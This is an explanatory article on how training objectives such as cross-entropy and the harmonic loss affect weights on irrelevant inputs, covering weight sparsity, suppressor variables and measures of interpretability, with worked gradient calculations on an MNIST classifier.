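# Training objectives that keep weights off irrelevant inputs: sparsity, readability and accuracy

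## What does it mean for training to produce readable weights?

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers. Some of these numbers come from the data, such as the brightness of a pixel. The others, called weights, are part of the network. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little until the outputs are mostly right. Because nobody chooses the final weights by hand, the network's makers cannot simply read them to learn why it gives good answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover the reasons behind a network's answers.

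One obstacle to reading the weights is that many of them may be nonzero even though they apply to inputs that carry no information about the answer. Nothing in the list of weights distinguishes these from the ones that matter. A researcher can try to separate them after training, or change the training objective so that the irrelevant weights go to zero during training.

### A classifier small enough to read

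MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs. The simplest network for it has a single layer, with one weight for every pairing of a pixel and a digit: 7,840 weights in all. To score an image as a 3, the classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness (x) by that pixel's weight for 3 (w) and adds up the products:

score for 3 = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

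This kind of sum is a dot product. Nine more of them give the scores for the other digits. Scores can be of any size, including negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of 3 = exp(score for 3) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all ten digits)

Training also requires a single number that measures how badly the classifier did, called the loss or training objective. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right digit. If the image is a 3 and all ten scores are 0, every digit gets a probability of 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. Raising the score for 3 to 2 and leaving the others at 0 increases the probability of 3 to 0.45 and reduces the loss to 0.80. With a score of 4, the probability is 0.86 and the loss is 0.15.

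Calculus supplies the direction of change. For each weight there is a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that one weight rose a little. All 7,840 slopes together make up the gradient. In its simplest form, a gradient step moves every weight a short way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The computer then repeats this with the next few images. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, trained this one-layer classifier on 64 images at a time, with a learning rate of 0.001. They went through MNIST's 60,000 training images ten times, which took more than 9,000 steps. They call the final combination of dot products, softmax and loss a cross-entropy layer.

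Training accuracy is the share of training images that the classifier gets right. Test accuracy is the same share for images not used in training, and it is the one that matters, because a network with enough weights can simply memorise its training images. In an effect known as grokking, a network may fit its training data perfectly after a thousand steps but need a hundred thousand to do well on new data.

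Each digit has 784 weights, one for each pixel, so they can be displayed as an image. Baek and colleagues did this for two classifiers, one trained with cross-entropy and one with their harmonic loss, which scores a digit by distance instead of by dot product. The harmonic weights look like the digits themselves, with almost nothing around the border, where the images are nearly always black. The cross-entropy weights are much harder to recognise and include nonzero weights around the border. Baek and colleagues write that cross-entropy "lacks an incentive" to bring those weights to zero. Test accuracy was 92.49% for the harmonic classifier and 92.50% for the other, a difference of one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000. Weights that look quite different can therefore classify digits almost equally well, which leaves some room to choose between them on other grounds.

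### Four kinds of sparsity

Sparse means mostly zero, but researchers apply the word to at least four different things, and a network can be sparse in one of them without being sparse in the others.

The simplest property is weight sparsity, which means that most of the weights are exactly zero. The number of nonzero weights is called L0. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. At that rate, the digit classifier would have about eight nonzero weights for all ten digits.

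Activation sparsity concerns what happens on a particular input. Larger networks have layers of neurons between input and output. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and passes it on. If most activations are zero on any given input, the network has sparse activations, whatever its weights are. Mixture-of-experts models are easy to mistake for sparse ones because they switch on only a few of their blocks for each word. But nearly all their weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count them as dense.

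Input sparsity means that the network ignores most of its inputs. The digit classifier ignores a pixel only if all ten of that pixel's weights are zero. Weight sparsity does not guarantee this. If 90% of the 7,840 weights are zero, the remaining 784 could be spread one per pixel, and even pixels in the blank corners would still affect some digit's score.

A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one task, and circuit sparsity means that few connections join its parts. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by a researcher on the sparse-transformer work, explains that zeroing most weights automatically makes the connections sparse, provided that one accepts the network's own neurons and channels as the parts. There are other ways to reduce the number of connections, but zeroing weights leaves no doubt that the removed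 connections are gone.

Even so, a network that is sparse in any of these senses can still be hard to read. In their sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several neurons or channels that also served other functions, though to a much lesser degree than in dense models. Some parts carried information in how strongly they were active, so a description of when they switch on would be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an older, more discouraging case. An activation function called SoLU let a few strongly active neurons suppress the rest, and more neurons did come to stand for a single concept. But many other features were squeezed together in the weakly active neurons, where they were harder to see, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again.

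### How researchers measure readability

Nobody has a direct measure of how readable weights are. Baek and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ground truth, since for most tasks no one knows what the ideal internal representation would look like. Researchers use proxies instead, and four are common.

The digit pictures are an example of the first, visible templates, where a person plots the weights and sees whether they resemble something. This method can be used only on layers whose inputs are pixels or something else a person can look at.

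Low dimensionality is another stand-in for readability. A network represents an input as a list of activations, which we can treat as a point in space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these points spread out most, and the "explained variance" is the share of the spread that the first few directions cover. Baek and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31, which is like adding hours on a 31-hour clock. With the harmonic loss, two directions covered all of the variance in 14 of 20 runs, and the points lay on a circle. With cross-entropy, two directions covered 35% to 63% of the variance.

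Cross-entropy can also score higher on this measure. On a task about whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 5, two directions explained 86% to 98% of the variance with cross-entropy and only 64% to 92% with the harmonic loss. Yet the paper describes the harmonic groups as tidier, based on the plots, because the cross-entropy groups were stretched out. Stretching a group along one line can raise its explained variance. The measure doesn't show whether the directions mean anything or whether the network uses them.

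Circuit size takes more work to measure. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they pruned the network, switching off parts by freezing them at their average activation, to find the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 (roughly an 86% probability on the right answer). They then counted the remaining links and averaged the counts across tasks. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". It doesn't show whether the intact network solves the task in the same way, and Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used pruning to find a circuit of about 30 parts for a deliberately nonsensical task.

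The most demanding stand-in asks whether a written description predicts behaviour. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, apply it to one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the network's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for what those places have in common. In one network trained on children's stories, a weight turned out to matter around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they switch the weight back on only where the rule applies and see how much of the damage this repairs:

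recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) ÷ (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss)

A good rule has a recovery near 1, and turning the weight on only where the rule does not apply should repair almost nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a recovery of at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second. They reject any rule that applies to more than half of the text, and they repeat the test on ten stretches of text that the language model never saw. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one sparse model and 10% in another. These rates are far higher than in the dense models they tried, but most nonzero weights in a sparse model still have no short description that passes. A description that passes explains when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

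None of the four shows whether people understand the network any better. Barez and colleagues propose testing that directly by asking people to predict what a network will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and comparing their scores. They also complain that current practice favours persuasive explanations over faithful ones, which describe what the network really computes.

### Designing the objective or explaining afterwards

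Most interpretability work is post hoc. Someone trains a network in the ordinary way, and someone else tries to explain it later.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues at length against training a network first and explaining it later, because ordinary training gives the later explainer nothing to rely on. A standard loss measures only prediction, so whether the network's internals split into meaningful parts is left to luck. The paper also criticizes the usual tools for explaining a trained network. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads some fact out of a network's activations, can show that the fact is present but not that the network uses it. Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as combinations of a few features, but those features vary with the random start. Blanking out part of an input to see whether it mattered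 creates an input unlike anything in the training data. (If a grey square covers the middle of an 8, the classifier's answer reflects the square as well as the missing strokes.) Even a faithful explanation may be somewhat arbitrary, the paper adds, because two networks with the same accuracy can work in different ways. The two digit classifiers are a mild example.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that built-in constraints complicate optimisation and make training more resource-intensive. By contrast, Madsen and colleagues report a small penalty for their 8-billion-parameter model that does not grow with scale. But their method routes predictions through a library of labelled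 concepts and does not try to remove weights, so we can infer little from it about the compute that sparse weights would require.

A new training objective also doesn't make existing networks more readable. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the leading systems, and their attempts to link a sparse model to an existing dense one are preliminary. The short post on sparsity describes having to train a new model as a drawback, but one worth accepting because the resulting circuits are so clean.

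How serious these objections are depends on the network. Retraining a digit classifier takes minutes, so anyone who needs to read its weights might as well train it to be readable. For a large language model, the cost of retraining could be reason enough not to. The two approaches also overlap more than the argument implies, since pruning a sparse transformer to find its circuits is post hoc analysis. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the sparse-transformer work, presents sparse training as a complement to the study of dense networks.

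### The question and its three tests

The question is whether a training objective alone can bring the weights on irrelevant inputs to zero without making the network less accurate or harder to train. An irrelevant input carries no information about the label on its own, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image.

The obvious test is whether the weights on irrelevant inputs are zero, because many nearly zero weights can together have a large effect. The weight pictures from Baek and colleagues mark every value below 0.01 in the same colour, so 0.009 looks the same as zero. If a smudge lit up 400 border pixels at full brightness, weights of 0.009 on those pixels would add 3.6 to a digit's score, enough to multiply its odds against any digit with no such weights by more than 30.

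The next measure is accuracy on test data, compared with that of the same network trained with an ordinary loss. For language models, the equivalent measure is the loss on unseen text, because there is often no single right next word.

The remaining test is whether training is stable. The loss should fall without sudden spikes, different random starts should lead to similar results, and the neurons should stay in use. Gao and colleagues report that their procedure leaves many neurons dead, which wastes part of the large amount of compute it uses.

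## Why does cross-entropy leave weight on irrelevant inputs?

Training changes a weight only through the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so this slope explains why weight stays on an irrelevant input. For a one-layer classifier, the slope is easy to derive, and it depends on whether the input is constant, varies at random, or carries a copy of the noise in another input.

### The slope of a single weight

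Let z_k be the score for digit k and p_k the probability that softmax assigns to it. Let y_k be 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. If the right digit is c, the loss on one image is

loss = −log p_c = −z_c + log(exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_9))

Now raise z_k a little. The logarithm on the right rises at the rate exp(z_k) ÷ (sum of all ten exponentials), which is p_k. The term −z_c falls at rate 1 if k is the right digit and otherwise stays put. The loss therefore changes at the rate p_k − y_k. The score z_k contains the product w_kj·x_j, where x_j is the brightness of pixel j and w_kj is that pixel's weight for digit k, so z_k changes at the rate x_j when the weight changes. Multiplying the two rates gives

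slope of w_kj = (p_k − y_k) · x_j

For a batch of images, the computer adds up or averages these slopes.

Suppose the image is a 3, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.45 of being a 3 and 0.061 of being each other digit. For a pixel of brightness 0.8, the slope of the loss is −0.44 for the 3's weight and 0.05 for each of the others. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step raises the 3's weight by 0.00044 and lowers the other nine by 0.00005 each.

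Cross-entropy depends on a weight only through the model's predicted probabilities, so minimizing it does not shrink a weight that has no effect on them.

Even useful pixels keep part of their random starting weights. The ten probabilities add up to 1 and so do the ten values of y_k, so a pixel's ten slopes add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the sum of the pixel's ten weights therefore never changes from its random starting value. This leftover amount is visible in a plot of the weights, but it doesn't affect predictions, because adding the same amount to all ten weights raises all ten scores equally, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

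Baek and colleagues similarly suggest that the groups in their remainder task are stretched out because cross-entropy does not push irrelevant variation to zero. This fits the algebra, since the loss stays the same when a representation moves in a direction that changes every class's score by the same amount.

### Pixels that are always black

If a pixel is black in every training image, x_j is always 0, so the slope for its weight is exactly 0 and the weight ends training where it began. A more elaborate optimiser doesn't change this. Adam, a popular method, adjusts each weight's step size using its past slopes, but here those slopes are all 0.

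A weight's starting value depends on the software. A common default draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With 784 pixels, the range is ±1/28, or about ±0.036, and about 28% of the weights start within 0.01 of zero. The other 72% would appear nonzero on a plot with a cutoff at 0.01, even if training never changed them. Baek and colleagues do not report their starting weights, so this is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for some of the nonzero border weights in their cross-entropy classifier.

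These leftover weights have no effect while the pixel stays black, because its input is zero. When pixels do light up, the leftovers do less harm than small weights that all have the same sign, because their random signs mostly cancel. The smudge from the earlier example, which lit up 400 border pixels, would typically change the odds between two digits by a factor of about 1.8, instead of more than 30.

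Many programs subtract the average brightness from every pixel before training, so a pixel that is always black has the same negative value in every image, and the slope for its weight is no longer zero. Such a constant input works as an intercept, a fixed amount added to each digit's score, which helps the classifier allow for some digits being more common than others. The weights on all the constant pixels get identical slopes and so change by the same amount, which leaves the random differences between them in place.

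One easy way to keep weights off black pixels without replacing cross-entropy is to start every weight at zero. In a network with hidden layers, the hidden neurons would then all receive the same updates and stay identical. A one-layer classifier doesn't have this problem, because y_k differs between digits from the first step.

The other is weight decay, which in its simplest form multiplies every weight by (1 − learning rate × decay) at each step. Over the 9,380 steps of the MNIST run, at its learning rate of 0.001, the share of a black pixel's weight that survives is:

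| Decay | Share of the starting weight left | Largest possible leftover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.000003 |

The weakest of these settings, 0.01, which Baek and colleagues used in their arithmetic experiments, would have little effect here. A decay of 1 would shrink the border weights almost to zero. Repeated multiplication never makes a weight exactly zero, but a penalty on absolute values (L1) can. A decay of 1 would also shrink the useful weights, so it might reduce accuracy somewhat.

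Baek and colleagues report no cross-entropy run on MNIST with zero starting weights or strong weight decay, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the difference at the border comes from the loss and how much from the random start. They are right that cross-entropy doesn't remove these weights, but the weights come from the random start rather than the loss.

### Inputs that are pure noise

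Suppose a pixel flickers at random, independently of the digit and all other pixels. Its slope on a single image is usually not zero, but over many images the positive and negative slopes should cancel when the weight is zero.

With unlimited data, cross-entropy pushes the weight on an irrelevant input to zero. Suppose the right class in a two-class problem leads by 2 points, which gives a loss of 0.127. If a noise input adds or subtracts 1 point with equal chance, the lead is either 3 or 1, and the loss is either 0.049 or 0.313, for an average of 0.181. Losing a point of lead raises the loss more than gaining a point lowers it, so on average the classifier does best to ignore the input.

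Real training sets are finite, so some noise will match the labels by chance. With ten training examples, two equally common labels and 784 coin-flip inputs, an average of one or two inputs will agree with the label in all ten examples or disagree in all ten. Putting weight on one of these lowers the training loss as much as putting weight on a real cause would. The largest chance correlation among 784 noise inputs typically falls from about 0.3 with 100 examples to about 0.014 with 60,000.

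If the inputs outnumber the examples, a model can generally classify the whole training set perfectly from noise alone. The weights then also grow. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) notes that cross-entropy can make weights grow without bound "in pursuit of confident predictions".

Once a set of weights gets every training example right, doubling all of them doubles the correct class's lead in score on every example. This lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so no finite set of weights is the best one. With two classes, a probability of 99% requires a lead of 4.6 points and 99.99% requires 9.2. Each further tenfold cut in the wrong class's probability requires another 2.3. Baek and colleagues show this with two training points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), one for each class. The size of the cross-entropy weights was still growing after that of the harmonic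 weights had levelled off.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. Data are linearly separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. On such data, they proved, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights (by L2 norm) that give every training example a lead of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. A similar result holds for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

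The proof also shows why noise inputs almost always get nonzero weights. As the weights grow, examples with large leads stop contributing to the slope, because their loss falls exponentially. ŵ is therefore a weighted sum of only the hardest examples, those with the smallest leads. A noise input's weight in ŵ is the same weighted sum of its values in those few examples, which will almost never be exactly zero, so its weight grows along with the useful ones. An always-black pixel has a weight of exactly zero in ŵ, so its leftover weight from the random start stays in the remainder and slowly becomes small compared with the growing weights.

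The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit at a rate of only about 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share of them that the network got wrong fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Larger weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, which raised the loss, while the boundaries between classes improved. Weight growth therefore doesn't prove that a network is overfitting, but it makes weights harder to compare between runs of different lengths.

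The theorem covers plain gradient descent on a linear classifier and some special cases of deeper networks. In one of the paper's tests, Adam also classified every training example correctly, but its weights converged to a different direction. The theorem also requires separable data. Judging by its test accuracy, the one-layer MNIST classifier almost certainly doesn't classify all its training images correctly, so its weights on noisy pixels should settle at finite values.

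Any fixed amount of L2 weight decay stops the weights from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't specifically target those on noise. Soudry and colleagues cite an older result that, as an L2 penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal weights approach the same maximum-margin direction. Very light decay therefore gives much the same weights at a smaller scale, including those on noise. Heavier decay shrinks the useful weights along with the noise weights. More data is more selective because it weakens only the chance correlations.

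### Inputs that cancel noise

The third kind of input has no relation to the label, yet a good classifier needs it. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Let the label s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be independent noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. The two inputs are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. A classifier that uses only x₂ is right half the time. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) is always right.

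If the classifier must ignore x₂, its best answer is the sign of x₁. This answer is wrong when the noise d has the opposite sign to the label s and is larger in magnitude. If s is +1 and d is −1.7, for example, x₁ is −0.7 and the classifier gets the label wrong. Its accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is above −1, which is 84.1%. Setting the weight on x₂ to zero therefore lowers accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another input.

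Gradient descent gives the suppressor x₂ a nonzero weight in two stages. If both weights start at zero, the average slope for x₂ is zero because d and s are unrelated, so the weight on x₁ rises first. The examples that the classifier then gets wrong, or barely gets right, are mostly those in which the noise opposes the label, and in these x₂ has the opposite sign to s. By the time the weight on x₁ reaches 1, the average slope for x₂ is about 0.18, and gradient descent makes its weight negative. With enough data, the maximum-margin solution here is exactly (1, −1), so the weights grow without bound in that direction, which cancels the noise.

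Real suppressors rarely cancel all of the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a version in which the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best possible classifier then has weights in the ratio

w₂ ÷ w₁ = −c · s₁ ÷ s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the correlation is zero. In one of the paper's settings, the noise correlation c is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the two weights almost equal in size. Using both inputs raises the best possible accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%. If the noise in the first input had three times the standard deviation of the noise in the second, with a correlation of 0.9, the suppressor's weight would be 2.7 times the useful input's. Keeping only the largest weights therefore does not reliably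 identify the inputs that carry information about the label.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. The paper also mentions lighting in photographs. A corner of a photograph may show none of the object but still record how bright the scene was.

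Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, put numbers on another medical example. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Suppose the test reads 130. If the patient ate 110 units of carbohydrate, the model predicts 129 without diabetes, so breakfast explains the reading. If the patient ate only 20 units, the model predicts 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, which points to diabetes. A good classifier therefore puts a negative weight on carbohydrates. Someone who read the weights literally might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

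A suppressor is useful only while it is related to the noise in the other input. If the noise disappears from both inputs in the two-input example, the weights (1, −1) still classify every case correctly. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise remarks that losing the suppressor need not hurt a model trained to use it. But if x₂ becomes noise unrelated to the noise in x₁, accuracy drops to 76.0%, which is worse than if the classifier had never used x₂.

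### Should a suppressor count as important?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a model should list a suppressor among the important inputs. Haufe and colleagues say it should not. They propose that a method should mark an input as important only if it is statistically related to the label. They are concerned about how people use explanations. A doctor who learns that age is important to a diagnosis will probably think that age affects the disease. A company may wrongly conclude that a hiring model favours one sex when the model is using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another measurement.

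Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a range of popular methods and found that most, including the weights themselves, fail this test by giving a suppressor nonzero importance. The Pattern method, which measures each input's covariance with the model's output, passes. In the two-input example, the output is s, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂.

However, looking at inputs one at a time can miss essential ones. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the exclusive-or (XOR) function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two coin flips is heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the output, but the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe accept that one-at-a-time measures are not enough. Their alternative is based on what would happen if someone intervened to set the other inputs instead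 of only observing them. It gives breakfast no importance for diabetes, but it requires knowing which variables cause which, and the training data alone generally can't provide that.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, take the opposite position. For them, an input has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the label once all the other inputs are known. By this rule a suppressor is important, and a redundant input is not, however closely it follows the label. The two definitions thus disagree in both directions:

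| Input | Related to the label by itself? | Adds information to the other inputs? | Accuracy lost if the best classifier can't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-black pixel | No | No | None |
| Independent noise | No | No | None |
| Suppressor x₂ | No | Yes | 15.9 points |
| One of two XOR inputs | No | Yes | 50 points |
| Noisy copy of a perfect input | Yes | No | None |

Ewald and colleagues treat both definitions as legitimate answers to different questions, and note that no single score can answer both. A doctor may want to know which blood markers are associated with a disease, or which of them the clinic must measure to predict it as well as possible. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw a related distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses, while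 a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the biology than about any particular model. The biologist should be wary of zero weights, since a sparse model may keep one gene from a correlated group and drop others that are just as informative.

The second definition is more useful for choosing a training objective, because removing only inputs that add nothing to the rest could, in principle, lose no accuracy. Removing every input that is unrelated to the label by itself would also remove suppressors, which would lower accuracy. The first definition still matters when interpreting the trained weights. The weight of −1 on x₂ correctly describes the classifier's calculation, but a reader who takes it as evidence that x₂ by itself is related to the label will be wrong. Sparsity doesn't solve this problem. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scrutinizing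 XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that even a sparse classifier may need suppressors to perform at its best.

So an irrelevant input can have a nonzero weight because the weight doesn't affect the training loss, because it lowers that loss by overfitting, or because it improves predictions on new data too. We can't tell which from the size of the weight. A better test is to remove the input, retrain the classifier and measure its loss on new data. The loss stays the same if the input was an always-black pixel, tends to fall slightly if it was noise, and rises if it was a suppressor.

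Each result needs a different remedy. Zero starting weights or enough weight decay will keep weight off the black pixels with almost no downside. For noise, the remedy is more data, or a penalty that keeps a weight only if it lowers the loss by more than chance would. A suppressor should keep its weight, with a note explaining its role to the reader.

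## How does the harmonic loss work?

With the harmonic loss, the final layer scores a class by treating its 784 weights as a picture and measuring how far the input image is from it. This gives the weight on an always-black pixel a gradient that usually moves it towards zero, whereas cross-entropy leaves that weight at its initial value.

### From distances to probabilities

Let x be the input, written as a list of numbers, and w_k the list of weights for class k. The distance between them is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

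d_k = ‖w_k − x‖ = √((w_k1 − x_1)² + (w_k2 − x_2)² + …)

The probability of class k falls as a power of this distance:

p_k = d_k^(−n) ÷ (sum of d_j^(−n) over all classes j)

The harmonic exponent n is positive and stays fixed during training. As in cross-entropy, the loss is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Researchers call a class's list of weights its prototype, because examples of the class should end up near it.

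Take an image with only two pixels, of brightness 0.6 and 0.8, three classes, and n = 2:

| Class | Prototype | Distance | 1 ÷ distance² | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | 25 | 0.833 |
| B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.133 |
| C | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.033 |

If the right class is A, the loss is 0.18. If it is C, the loss is 3.40.

Because d^(−n) equals exp(−n log d), applying softmax to the scores −n log d_k gives the same probabilities. The harmonic loss is therefore ordinary cross-entropy with a different score, and *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* computes it this way. Implementations define n differently. In *Comparing LightGBM models using Harmonic CE Loss vs softmax CE Loss*, mthorrell (2025) uses a distance layer copied from elsewhere that raises the squared distance to the power −n, so a setting of 2 there corresponds to n =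 4 in the formula above.

### Choosing the exponent

A larger exponent n makes probability fall more sharply with distance. In the example, class A's probability rises from 0.625 with n = 1 to 0.974 with n = 4.

The choice of n matters most when there are many classes. A language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). If all the wrong tokens are equally far away, the right token's prototype must be 50,000 times nearer than the others to get a probability of one half with n = 1, but only about 1.5 times nearer with n = 28.

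Baek and colleagues suggest setting n to roughly the square root of the number of dimensions in the representation or the number of directions in which the data vary, whichever is smaller. They scale n this way because distances between random points become more alike as dimensions are added. In 768 dimensions, these distances typically vary by only 2% or 3%. With n = 1, being 2.5% nearer raises a class's odds by only 2.5%, but with n = 28 it doubles them. Raising n with the square root of the number of dimensions keeps the effect of a typical difference in distance about the same size.

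The rule gives n = 28 for GPT-2, a small language model whose representations have 768 numbers. Baek and colleagues used n = 1 for their small arithmetic networks. When they tried values from 1 to 10 on two of the arithmetic tasks, the simpler networks did best with n = 1, while transformers seemed to benefit from a slightly larger value.

### The slope of a weight

Written out in full, the loss on one example is

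loss = n log d_c + log(sum of d_j^(−n) over all classes j)

Let y_k again be 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. If d_k rises a little, the second term changes at the rate −n·p_k ÷ d_k. The first term changes at the rate n ÷ d_k if k is the right class, and otherwise stays put. Together these give n(y_k − p_k) ÷ d_k. The distance itself changes at the rate (w_kj − x_j) ÷ d_k when weight w_kj rises, and multiplying the two rates gives

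slope of w_kj = n(y_k − p_k)(w_kj − x_j) ÷ d_k²

The cross-entropy slope is (p_k − y_k)·x_j. The harmonic slope has the same error term but depends on the gap between the weight and the input, so it can be nonzero even when the input is zero.

A gradient step moves each weight against the slope of the loss, so it pulls the right class's prototype straight towards the example with strength n(1 − p) ÷ d and pushes every other prototype straight away from it with strength np ÷ d. Here p and d are the probability and distance for the prototype being moved. In the two-pixel example with A as the right class, the pull on A is 1.67, the push on B is 0.53 and the push on C is 0.07. If B were right, the pull on B would be 3.47 and the push on A would be 8.33, because A would be wrong and very close. The loss rises without limit as a wrong prototype approaches an example, unless the right prototype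 approaches it too.

### Where the prototypes settle

Training stops moving a prototype when the pulls and pushes from all the examples cancel. Setting the sum of the slopes to zero and solving for w_k gives

w_k = (sum of a_i·x_i) ÷ (sum of a_i)

a_i = (1 − p_i) ÷ d_i² if example i belongs to class k

a_i = −p_i ÷ d_i² if it belongs to another class

where p_i is the probability of class k on example i, and d_i is the distance from that example to w_k. This is not a recipe for computing w_k, since the a_i themselves depend on it, but it does describe where a prototype can come to rest. After division by their sum, the coefficients add up to 1.

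Theorem 3 in Baek and colleagues describes the resting place more simply, as a convex combination of the class's own examples, meaning an average with no negative coefficients. In the proof, they argue that the pushes from other classes roughly balance out. They give those classes positive coefficients, then drop these terms as negligible. With the correct signs, the coefficients are negative, and they aren't always small enough to ignore.

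A case with one input shows the size of the effect. Let class A have examples at 1 and 3, let class B have examples at −1 and −3, and set n = 2. The two prototypes can settle at √3 and −√3, or about ±1.73. The coefficients for A's prototype are:

| Example | Class | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.81 |
| 3 | A | 0.27 |
| −1 | B | −0.06 |
| −3 | B | −0.02 |

If we drop the two negative terms and rescale the others, the formula gives 1.5 instead of 1.73. Neither equals the class mean of 2.

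The centre of a class also depends on the exponent n. If the other prototypes are far away, each of the class's own examples has a coefficient roughly proportional to d^(n−2). With n = 2, all the examples count about equally and the prototype lies near their mean. With n = 1, nearer examples count more, so the prototype lies closer to a median. With n = 28, an example that is 10% farther away counts about 12 times as much, so unusual examples have a large influence.

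### Why the border weights go to zero

If a pixel is black in every image, its value x_j is always 0. The weight w_kj is a weighted average of the pixel's values, with coefficients that add up to 1, so it is also 0. This doesn't depend on the approximation in Theorem 3, because the weighted average of a constant is that constant even if some coefficients are negative.

The slope for such a pixel is n(y_k − p_k)·w_kj ÷ d_k², a multiple of the weight itself. Images of the right digit shrink the weight, and images of other digits enlarge it. The shrinking effect is larger when each prototype is much nearer to its own class. If two classes overlap heavily and one is rare, a nonzero border weight can lower the loss, because it keeps the rare class's prototype a little farther from every image. The border weights reported for MNIST are almost zero, so the shrinking effect was evidently larger there.

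One could read these zeros as a judgement that the border is irrelevant. A simple way to test that reading is to change the code for black. Programs that subtract the mean brightness from every pixel often divide the result by the standard deviation as well. A forum post, *MNIST mean and std*, computes these as 0.1307 and 0.3081. Black then becomes

(0 − 0.1307) ÷ 0.3081 = −0.42

The same formula for w_kj now gives −0.42 for every border weight. If the prototypes are recoded in the same way as the images, every distance grows by the same factor, 1 ÷ 0.3081, so the probabilities don't change. The classifier is the same, but none of its border weights is zero. With black ink on white paper, where the border has brightness 1, every border weight would be 1.

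So a harmonic weight records a typical value of the input, not its relevance. Four kinds of pixel illustrate the difference:

| Pixel | Harmonic weight | Helps to tell digits apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Always black, coded as 0 | 0 | No |
| Always black, coded as −0.42 | −0.42 | No |
| Random flicker averaging 0.5 | About 0.5 for every digit | No |
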